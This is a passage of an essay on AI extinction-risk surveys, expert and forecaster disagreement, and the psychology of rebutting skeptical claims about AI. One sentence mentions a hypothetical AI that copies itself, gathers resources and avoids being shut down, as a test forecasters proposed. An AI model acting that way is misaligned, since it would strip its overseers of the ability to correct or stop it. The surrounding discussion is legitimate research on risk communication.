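The best-known numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its survey includes a question on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the 2023 figures for that question, which 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers surveyed answered. AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026, the month of Coxon's resignation. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results.

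| | 2023 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Chance of extinction or similar, median | 5% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction or similar, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even odds that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even odds that machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

Campaigners quote the median, which doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. The doubling also depended on a small number of answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. If a couple of dozen of them had answered slightly lower, the pooled median would have stayed under 10%.

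The last two rows give reason to doubt these numbers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job, yet the researchers put the two dates 56 years apart. AI Impacts says it isn't clear why.

The respondents also do not represent the whole field. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the companies building the most powerful models are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

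Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down his invitation to the survey's 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Refusals like his could skew the sample, since people who find the questions silly have little reason to answer them. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that every respondent who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the four wordings gave similar results in 2023, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth, so one odd phrase didn't produce the number. But all four wordings mention extinction, so the answers can't show how much researchers think about it unprompted.

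A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted thousands of answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. The team collected its answers in the summer of 2024, within about half a year of the latest AI Impacts round, so timing explains little of the difference between the two surveys' results.

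The two findings are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about deepfakes. AI Impacts' respondents seem to think this way. Of them, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a very powerful AI with badly set goals. A skeptic who quotes the 3% and a campaigner who quotes the 10% are both quoting real results, but a reader who sees both numbers may well conclude that one side is lying.

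Careless paraphrase makes expert rebuttals easier to dismiss. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, describes the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question also covered futures in which people survive but are disempowered, and it did not include the condition that we keep building. A skeptical author who checks the wording can easily make Scher look careless.

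The word "catastrophe" can also mislead lay readers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. This sounds far more alarming than AI Impacts' result to readers who don't know that a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

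Newspapers and websites have polled researchers since Coxon resigned, but on a much smaller scale. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Of those who answered, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of catastrophe before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to give a number.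 Neither poll is large enough to show whether the events of 2026 changed researchers' minds.

### Whether the skeptics just haven't read the arguments

People who worry about extinction often suspect that skeptical colleagues don't know the arguments they reject. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people with a background in machine learning. Most were academics, and about ten worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated."

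Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it, although it names a central step in the argument for the risk. Those who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

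Field concludes that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research, which suggests that a clear explanation would change minds. But people who are already worried could also be reading about safety and learning its vocabulary because of that worry. Similarly, people who know what a "rising sign" is are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, but this isn't evidence that astrology is true.

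The survey results don't show which of the two readings is right. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Much of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship in AI safety. They knew the terms much better than everyone else and disagreed far more strongly that the risks are overstated. In a sample of 111, ten such people could produce most of a correlation that size. Experts who already cared about safety may also have been more likely to answer the survey, as Field acknowledges.

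In the study, Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, including an explanation of the danger by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to distinguish from chance. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle to persuasion, Russell's text should have raised concern more, though a few pages may be too little to change someone's mind.

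Non-experts may be easier to persuade. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares gave a 13-minute talk on the case for extinction risk and Kestin then put objections to him. Among the 89 people whose before-and-after answers they could match, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

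This result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to explain the risk. But the audience had chosen to hear a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their starting estimates were about ten times the median AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no comparison group, people answered right after the event, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. A good skeptical speaker might have moved the same newcomers in the other direction.

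### Months of argument between forecasters

Informed people might converge after arguing at length, even if a short text is too little. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested this twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for several months in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts, explained their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers, with prizes to encourage accuracy and persuasion. The debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups on AI. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For an AI catastrophe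 that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%.

The institute then arranged a smaller, more intensive exchange, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants who were concerned about AI and eleven who were skeptical spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, debating and questioning one another. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.1% to 0.12% among the skeptics. The concerned group's median was still more than 150 times that of the skeptics.

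The researchers found little sign that participants had misunderstood one another or hadn't made an effort. Disagreement about the next few years didn't explain much of the gap either. The participants looked for events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator showing that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own estimates, learning whether this happened would close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap.

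The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed mostly about how the world changes. The skeptics thought that big changes usually take a long time and that an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, while the concerned group thought that a new kind of intelligence could change things very fast. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the danger is "far off", and scientists who answer skeptics as if they thought AI was harmless will miss this.

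It would be surprising if a newspaper article changed a casual reader's mind when eight weeks of discussion didn't change the minds of forecasters who were trying to understand each other. The Harvard event suggests that lay readers hold their views less firmly than those forecasters, so an article may still persuade them, but the next article can change their minds back.

Véliz cites the forecasters' disagreement as a reason for skepticism. The Irish Times quotes her comparing the superforecasters' low figures with the 30.5% chance that a group of nine forecasters gave to AI killing most of humanity by 2200. Predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", she writes. She is partly comparing answers to different questions, since one deadline is a century later than the other. But her main point still holds, because the tournament's two groups differed by a factor of eight on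 the same question.

### What a correction leaves behind

Some skeptical claims are false, and scientists should find these easier to rebut. But people go on using information after they have accepted that it is wrong. Psychologists have known this for decades and call it the continued influence effect.

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published a well-known version of the classic warehouse fire experiment in 1994. Participants read a series of short messages about the fire, presented as reports coming in from the scene. They first read that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and later that this was wrong and the closet was empty. Afterwards, they remembered the correction and could repeat it, but when asked why there was so much smoke or what caused the explosions, many still mentioned the paint and gas.

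*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* attributes the lasting influence of corrected misinformation to how memory works. Memory has to be stable but also take in new facts, so old information lingers beside its correction and fades only slowly. People also need a cause for what happened. In Johnson and Seifert's study, people relied much less on the corrected claim that paint and gas had fuelled a fire when they were given another explanation, such as signs of arson.

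Pinker's claim that nobody was trying to build AGI could linger in the same way. A reader might accept the correction and still feel that serious people don't try to build it. False alarming stories about AI would probably linger too, though nobody seems to have repeated the fire experiment with claims about AI, whether reassuring or alarming.

Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, combined 205 results from 74 reports, with about 61,000 participants. Corrections improved beliefs by an average of d = 0.19, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.06 to 0.43, so the average effect could be zero or moderately large. They describe the corrections as unsuccessful on average.

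Corrections worked better when they were detailed rather than brief, when people probably already knew both sides of the issue, and when the issue didn't divide political parties. They worked less well on health than on other subjects. AI has the advantage of not being a health topic, and scientists can supply the detail. But most people haven't heard both sides properly, and American liberals and conservatives have been moving apart on AI since 2023.

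These results also cover only corrections of false claims. Most of what skeptics say about extinction has not been shown to be true or false, so a meta-analysis of corrections can't predict how readers will respond when a scientist tells them that a reasonable forecast is less likely than they think.

### Odds, jargon and employers

The subject itself creates other difficulties. The fire experiment suggests that people give up a false explanation more easily when they get a true one to replace it. A doctor can offer one by showing what measles did before there was a vaccine, but someone writing about AI extinction risk has no earlier extinction to describe. That writer can point to the Hugging Face attack, but a skeptical reader may be reassured that nobody died.

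A scientist can offer a probability, but it will sound invented. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* reports that Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Both statements were honest, and a scientist can defend making them together because people often have to act on rough guesses. But a listener may only hear someone give a number and then take it back. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, has the same problem. Its best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and its second best is that it probably won't, but the odds are worryingly high.

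Numbers also change as people pass them on. The Irish Times combined Hubinger's ten-year estimate with Coxon's remark about the end of the decade, which included no percentage, and credited the "whistleblower" with a chance of more than 10% before the 2030 World Cup. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate correctly, but the summary at the top of the article says "this decade". If humanity survives to 2031, skeptics will be able to cite a failed prediction that neither man made.

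People can even find the same number reassuring. The Irish Times columnist ends by cheerfully pointing out that humans have an almost 90% chance of still existing in 2030.

Technical vocabulary is an easier problem, but people underestimate it. Most of Field's machine-learning experts had at best heard of "instrumental convergence", so readers of a popular book are unlikely to know the term. A third of the experts were unfamiliar even with "alignment", the usual word for getting AI systems to pursue what people want. A rebuttal that accuses an author of ignoring instrumental convergence will satisfy colleagues, but other readers won't understand it.

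Rebuttals can also fail because of who delivers them. The people who know most about the newest models usually work for the companies that make them. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, filmed interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and published twelve of them in autumn 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of DeepMind says it is at least 10% and calls that absurdly high. Their colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

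Viewers want to know why anyone would stay at a company whose product might kill everyone. Nanda answers that he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the danger. That may well be true, but someone who stayed for the salary could say the same thing. Leaving makes an expert only somewhat more credible, as Ball's dismissal of Coxon shows. Academics with no ties to the industry are easier to trust, but a skeptic can say that they haven't seen the latest systems. Palisade also admits that its interviewees aren't a representative sample, since it found them through its own contacts and most of those who agreed had something to say.

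Readers also have trouble telling which experts are qualified to speak about superintelligence. Baum's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* compares AI researchers who don't study superintelligence to television weather forecasters. Forecasters are the main source of environmental news for many Americans, and they used to be more skeptical about global warming than most other earth scientists. They know a great deal about the weather, but predicting the climate decades ahead takes different expertise. Baum thinks most AI researchers are in a similar position. Journalists ask them about superintelligence because they work on AI, although in 2018 most were building systems for narrow tasks. He adds that some may fear for their field's reputation, since earlier periods of excitement about AI ended in disappointment and lost funding.

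The comparison explains why "a professor of computer science disagrees" is such an effective reply to a warning, but it has become less apt since Baum wrote. Many AI researchers now work on general-purpose models, and as a group they aren't especially dismissive, since about half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. The climate scientists who briefed the forecasters also had established findings to share. An AI safety researcher briefing a skeptical colleague has some experiments and a long argument, and the colleague may understand both and still disagree.

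### What messages about consensus can do

On climate change, scientists avoid most of these problems by telling people that nearly all climate scientists, 97% by the best-known figure, agree that humans are warming the planet. People can understand this simple message without following the physics. Baum cites studies in which Americans who heard about the consensus became more likely to accept climate science and to support cutting emissions, including people whose politics gave them a reason to doubt it.

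The largest international test found more modest effects. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 10,527 people. Telling people about the consensus clearly improved their knowledge of how many scientists agree (d = 0.47). It had much less effect on their own beliefs about climate change (d = 0.06 to 0.10) and perhaps a tiny one on their worry (d = 0.05), and it didn't directly raise support for public action. The message had the most effect on people whose estimates of the consensus had been furthest off or who hadn't heard it before, including many who were right-leaning or had little trust in climate scientists. A second version, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, worked no better.

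Even when a scientific consensus exists and the message describes it accurately, most people learn what scientists think but change their own minds only slightly. Scientists have no consensus on AI extinction, so a scientist who claimed one would be saying something false, and a skeptical author would be right to point it out.

A scientist could report the disagreement accurately by saying that about half the researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. That might surprise a reader who thinks only cranks believe in the danger, but he would also learn that the other half gave a lower chance. The survey could even make some people less worried, such as the voters in The Argument's poll who expected AI to drive humanity extinct, because most of the researchers think that unlikely.

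The closest thing to a consensus message so far is a one-sentence statement from May 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed with the sentence in a poll two months later, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Neither poll tested whether hearing about the signatures changed anyone's mind. A list of signatures also can't show what share of researchers agree, and the executives' names may make people suspect that the warning is marketing.

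Baum suggested looking for agreement on smaller points first, and there is some. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, although they split almost evenly over whether progress should be faster, slower or about the same as now. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A scientist could truthfully tell the public about both findings, but they would do little to answer a book that calls the danger exaggerated. In Field's survey, 43% also thought the risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

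## Deciding whether to answer or stay silent

Even a good rebuttal usually changes minds only a little, so before writing one a scientist has to ask whether it is worth the effort and whether it could do harm. People who defend vaccines and climate science have argued about this for years, and psychologists have tested whether some of the harms they fear occur. Nobody seems to have run such tests on rebuttals to books about AI, so nearly all the evidence comes from other subjects.

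### The case for silence

A reply can spread the claim it answers. Suppose a skeptical book has sold 3,000 copies and a professor rebuts it in a national newspaper. Almost all her readers will be hearing of the book for the first time. Some may remember the claim but forget her answer. A few may buy the book and read another 200 pages of arguments that she didn't address.

A reply can also make an author look more important. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* describes how reporters, trying to be balanced, covered "both sides" of whether tobacco causes cancer and whether people are warming the planet, although one side was clearly right. A scientist who agrees to appear as one of two sides helps produce such coverage. This is less of a concern for AI extinction risk, since experts do disagree about it and a program that shows two of them disagreeing gives viewers a fair picture,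 than for plainly false claims, such as the claim that AI companies invented the danger.

Scientists who answer may also lose the debate. Baum cites George Marshall, who writes about climate communication and warns climate scientists not to debate professional deniers. The deniers have worse arguments but tend to be better at debating, especially on television. Baum wrote in 2018 that the same could happen with superintelligence if the subject ever had a class of professional debaters. Something close to that class now exists. Bender, Hanna and Marx host podcasts, and Pinker and Newport write bestsellers. They aren't deniers in Marshall's sense, but they have had far more practice with general audiences than most scientists.

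Baum adds that a professional contrarian may enjoy being criticized and gain from it. Criticism can also harm the critic, for example by creating a reputation for negativity or for wanting to restrict free speech. An AI developer who is criticized may become less willing to listen to advice about safety.

Despite these warnings, Baum suggests that spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI" may be productive, because public intellectuals care about their reputations. That seems a poor idea. Pinker made one clear factual error about AGI projects, but most of his case concerns open questions, and his admirers would probably take the slogan as an insult and stop listening.

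### What happens when nobody answers

The best evidence for replying comes from six online experiments with a total of 1,773 participants, published in 2019 by two psychologists at the University of Erfurt in Germany. Five were about vaccination against an invented disease called dysomeria, and one was about action on climate change. Some took place in Germany and others in the United States.

Participants first rated their attitude to the behavior that science supports, and their intention to carry it out. They then heard or read a radio discussion in which a science denier made two arguments. In one of them, a Mr. Miller said that nobody should be expected to get vaccinated until the vaccine was 100% safe. The psychologists randomly decided what came next. For some participants nobody answered Mr. Miller. For others, an advocate for science, Mr. Smith, answered in one of three ways:

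- Topic rebuttal: he gave the facts, for example that official laboratories independently check every batch of the vaccine.
- Technique rebuttal: he pointed out the bad reasoning. Mr. Miller was demanding the impossible, since no medical product is 100% safe, including aspirin.
- Both together.

Afterwards, participants answered the same questions. The table gives the combined results as g, the difference measured in standard deviations. A g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

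| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion, compared with before | −0.32 (−0.46 to −0.17) | −0.21 (−0.35 to −0.08) |
| Any reply, compared with no reply | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.60) | 0.57 (0.46 to 0.68) |
| Topic rebuttal, compared with no topic rebuttal | 0.21 (0.04 to 0.38) | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Technique rebuttal, compared with no technique rebuttal | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) | 0.31 (0.20 to 0.42) |
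| Both rebuttals, compared with only one | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.32) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |

The denier did the most damage when no advocate appeared. The figures of 0.49 and 0.57 are the differences between participants who heard a reply and those who didn't, so they measure the effect of a reply in this setting. That is a large effect for a few sentences by the standards of persuasion research.

Topic rebuttal and technique rebuttal both helped. Using both together had no detectable extra benefit, although the confidence intervals don't rule out a small one. A scientist can therefore choose whichever she does better. A virologist may prefer to give the facts, while someone who knows little virology can still explain why 100% safety is an unreasonable demand.

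The psychologists also looked for groups in which a reply might backfire and found none. American conservatives and people who already distrusted vaccines were more easily swayed by the denier, but they also benefited more from the replies. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are only suggestive. The result was slightly different in the climate experiment, which had just 148 participants. The denier made people less favourable to climate action but had no clear effect on their intention to act.

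People who cite these results in favor of debate tend to leave out that, in five of the six experiments, audiences usually ended up less favorable to the science than they had started, even when an advocate was there to answer. The advocate's reply only reduced the damage. The psychologists therefore qualify their advice to turn up. They say a scientist should refuse if that would cause the debate to be called off, because the audience is better off hearing neither side. They also accept that a scientist may have to stay away if the format isn't serious or her safety is at risk.

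This exception seldom matters for a book, which is already out, but it matters for podcasts, festivals and television programs that want two guests. A scientist invited to one should ask what the organizers will do if she declines. If they plan to interview the skeptic alone, the experimental evidence supports accepting. If they would cancel, her decision depends on the claim. The audience is better off without a program about a false claim, but if an honest discussion of extinction risk is cancelled, they miss arguments they could reasonably want to hear.

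### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Many scientists have heard that correcting a false belief can strengthen it. Psychologists have proposed two versions of this backfire effect. In the first, people hold the belief more firmly because the correction threatens their politics or identity. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a well-known example in a 2010 paper on political misperceptions. In the second, the correction repeats the false claim, which makes it more familiar, and people later mistake familiarity for truth.

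The familiarity version depended heavily on one unpublished manuscript from 2007. Ian Skurnik and two colleagues gave people a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, readers remembered many of the myths as facts and thought less of the vaccine than people who hadn't seen the flyer. Guides for educators and journalists later recommended repeating a myth as little as possible.

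Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) review several in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*. One team tested different ways of correcting flu vaccine myths, including Skurnik's own flyer, and questioned people again a week later. Every version reduced false beliefs. The flyer format did best, and a version that gave the facts without repeating the myths did worst. Another team tested older adults and waited up to three weeks, long enough that people should have forgotten the correction but still found the myth familiar. They still believed the myth less than at the start.

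A 2017 study found that corrections of vaccine myths backfired, but Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated it and could not reproduce the result. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* cites a review by Swire-Thompson and others, which concludes that familiarity backfire isn't robust and often results from how researchers designed the study. For example, if a survey question is unreliable, some people will score unusually well on it by luck. They will probably do worse the second time, and without a comparison group, the correction can seem to have misled them.

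The threat version of the backfire effect has held up only slightly better. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike, Blackley and colleagues, 2023) describes it as rare on current evidence. The Erfurt psychologists looked for it among the people who should have been most prone to it and didn't find it.

Much of this work comes from a single group of collaborators, which is a reason for caution. Ullrich Ecker of the University of Western Australia co-wrote all three of the Ecker and Prike papers. But the Erfurt team independently reached a similar conclusion. Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked with Ecker on the 2020 paper, had also earlier helped write some of the advice against repeating myths, so he had no obvious reason to want it to be wrong.

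A correction may do very little even if it doesn't backfire, as the meta-analysis of science corrections found. So a reply is unlikely to strengthen the belief it disputes, but scientists have good reason to doubt that it will achieve much.

### Whether a reply spreads an obscure claim

Most of these experiments used claims that people could already have heard, but the professor with the newspaper article will be introducing her readers to the claim by correcting it.

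Ecker and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people. For the first, they chose six true and six false statements from a set of 48, picking ones that were as unfamiliar as possible. One true statement was that Scotland's national animal is the unicorn. Some participants saw only the statements, laid out like social media posts. Others saw only a fact-check, which repeated the statement and labeled it true or false. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. A week later, participants answered questions that indirectly measured whether they believed the statements.

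Backfire had a good chance of occurring in this design, because the fact-checks offered no explanation that might help people remember them, and a week is long enough to forget a red cross next to a sentence. The results varied somewhat, but across the three experiments, people who had seen only the correction didn't believe the false claim more strongly than people who had seen nothing.

Prike and colleagues tried a more natural format with 1,156 people, also in three experiments. Participants read invented news stories. In one, a Tokyo football club drops its star player from an important match, and the chairman says this was not because of a failed drug test. A reader who hadn't heard about a drug test might well start to wonder, especially since the story gives no other reason. But the denial didn't increase belief in the drug test, either among people tested immediately or among others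 tested a week later.

In the third experiment, the researchers chose situations in which readers would distrust the denial, and this time they found mixed signs of backfire. This could matter for AI. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a company's denial that its warnings are marketing is the kind that people distrust. If somebody has to correct the claim that the warnings are marketing, an academic with no ties to the industry is a safer choice.

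These experiments measured belief and were designed to show everyone the correction, so they don't measure how many more people hear of a book because a famous scientist attacked it, or how many of them then read it. A correction could leave each reader no more misinformed and still help the author sell books. For an obscure work, the risk of publicizing it is a better argument for silence than the backfire effect.

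Skeptical claims about AI also differ from the claims about Scottish wildlife because most of them don't deserve a red cross. Suppose a scientist fairly describes Thorstad's objection to the argument about power-seeking and explains why she disagrees, but some readers who had never heard of him decide he is right. She has spread his argument, but it would be odd to call this a backfire, because the question is open and careful readers may side with him.

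### The 2023 Munk Debate

The best-known live debate on this question took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The Munk Debates, a ticketed public series, asked whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements.

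The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won. At the start, 67% agreed with the motion that AI is an existential threat and 33% disagreed, but an unusually high 92% said they could change their minds. The official results in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) show a three-point swing against the motion, so LeCun and Mitchell won, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still agreed with it.

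That looks like support for Marshall's warning, but the vote is poor evidence for several reasons.

The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organizers asked people to vote by email. Nobody outside the organization knows how many did, or whether annoyed or delighted people were more likely to reply. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a gain of four points for the skeptics, but an early figure put the final vote at 61% to 39%, which would be a gain of six. Even with a random sample of 500 audience members, the margin of error would be about four points.

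The scoring also favors whichever side starts behind. Imagine that both teams are equally persuasive and each wins over 10% of the other's supporters. The majority loses 6.7 points and gains 3.3:

67 − 6.7 + 3.3 = 63.6

That is a swing of 3.4 points against the motion, almost the same as the official result, although neither team argued better.

The example also shows what is wrong with a notice from Munk Debates (2023), which treats a net change of three points as if only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. In the example, 10% of the audience changed sides, but most of the switches cancelled out. The real share of the Munk audience that switched could be 3% or much higher, and we can't work it out from the published totals.

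Finally, everyone in the Toronto audience heard a reply to LeCun and Mitchell, so the vote can't show what would have happened if Bengio and Tegmark had stayed at home. A scientist deciding whether to accept an invitation needs that comparison. The Erfurt experiments included such a comparison, and the results favored turning up.

The debate still illustrates how hard the format is. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible but said that engineers would keep it docile, because nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. Mitchell thought that machines would remain below human ability for a long time and that talk of extinction drew attention away from real problems. Bengio and Tegmark had a few minutes to answer two cases that partly contradicted each other, for listeners who may never have heard either.

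The debate also caused confusion about numbers. Bengio mentioned estimates of 10 to 50% from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. These referred to the arrival of superhuman AI, but a written summary of the debate presented them as his estimate of existential risk, and he had to ask for a correction. In an article, he could have put the definition next to the number.

### How much of this applies to AI

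The Erfurt experiments are good evidence that somebody should answer a vaccine denier on the radio. A scientist deciding whether to answer a book that calls AI extinction risk exaggerated is in a different situation.

Mr. Smith could say that the scientific evidence is clear, but nobody can honestly say that about AI extinction. So the Erfurt experiments don't show how much a reply achieves when the question is still open. Technique rebuttal is also limited, because it works by exposing fallacies and many skeptical arguments aren't fallacious.

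It is also unclear what would count as success, since nobody can check whether readers who become more worried about extinction are closer to the truth. A better aim might be for readers to understand the argument they accept or reject, but none of these experiments measured understanding.

Timing may matter even more. In the experiments, participants who got a reply heard or read it straight after the denier's argument. Someone who finished *The AI Con* in June may never see a review that comes out in October. Suppose a reply is worth 0.5 standard deviations to a reader who sees it, about as much as in Erfurt, but only one reader in twenty does. Across all readers, the average benefit is

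0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

which is too small for any ordinary survey to detect. The reader who does see it has also had months to repeat the book's arguments to friends, and probably trusts its authors more than a scientist she has never heard of. Participants in Erfurt had no such attachment to Mr. Miller.

The experiments also don't show how long the benefit lasts, because participants answered immediately. In the climate study by Nyhan, Porter and Wood, similar gains faded with time.

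So the Erfurt results apply best to a live program in which a skeptic makes a false claim and a scientist can answer on the spot. They apply much less well to a book review. Even there, they are evidence against the idea that a reply is dangerous, though they don't show that it will have much effect.

### A way to decide

A scientist who is thinking about a reply can work through four questions:

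1. Reach: do the people who would see the reply already know the claim? Good signs are that students bring it up, journalists ask about it or a politician repeats it. A bestseller can still contain a claim that nobody noticed. If few people know it, leave it alone.
2. Kind of claim: is it false, open or right? A false claim that people are repeating deserves a correction. For an open one, a reply is worthwhile if the scientist has a reason or some evidence that readers haven't seen. If the claim is right, she should say so. If it is a guess about her motives, she will usually do better to give her reasons than to defend her sincerity.
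3. Audience: who would read the reply, and could it change anything for them? An article in a journal that only AI safety researchers read will please people who already agree. Undecided readers are a better audience than the author, who has a public position to defend.
4. Messenger: who is available, and would these readers trust that person? If the claim is about engineered viruses, a virologist should answer it. If it is about company motives, an employee of an AI company shouldn't. For a live debate, the messenger also has to be good at debating.

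It also helps to check whether someone else has already replied well, since sharing the best existing answer takes five minutes. After Coxon's resignation, dozens of people wrote about extinction within weeks, and one more essay probably added little.

Scientists can also write to the author privately. Nyhan and Reifler wrote to a random group of US state legislators, warning that fact-checkers could catch false statements and that this might hurt them at elections. According to *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, those legislators went on to make fewer false statements than the others. Authors may respond differently from legislators, and a threatening letter would be a bad way to approach them. But a polite note pointing out an error might get it fixed in the paperback, and it wouldn't publicize the book.

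For example, Pinker's statement about AGI projects was false, and it was worth correcting in early 2018 because it appeared in a widely read book and could be corrected by naming two companies. Today hardly anyone believes it, so scientists should bring it up only if somebody repeats it.

Marcus says he has never seen a careful account of how a machine would kill everyone. His complaint is well known and concerns an open question, so it deserves an answer. But the answer has to come from someone who knows about pathogens, weapons or infrastructure, because a machine-learning researcher who improvises a story about a virus will confirm the complaint.

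Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax has reached almost everybody, so answering it carries little risk of spreading it further. The hard part is choosing who answers, because a liberal professor or an Anthropic employee is unlikely to persuade his supporters. Either might do better to help a conservative whom those supporters trust.

The question of reach can be put into numbers. Let p be the share of the reply's readers who already know the claim. Suppose the reply improves the beliefs of those readers by an amount b, and worsens the beliefs of everyone else by an amount c, because it introduces them to the claim. The average effect is

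b × p − c × (1 − p)

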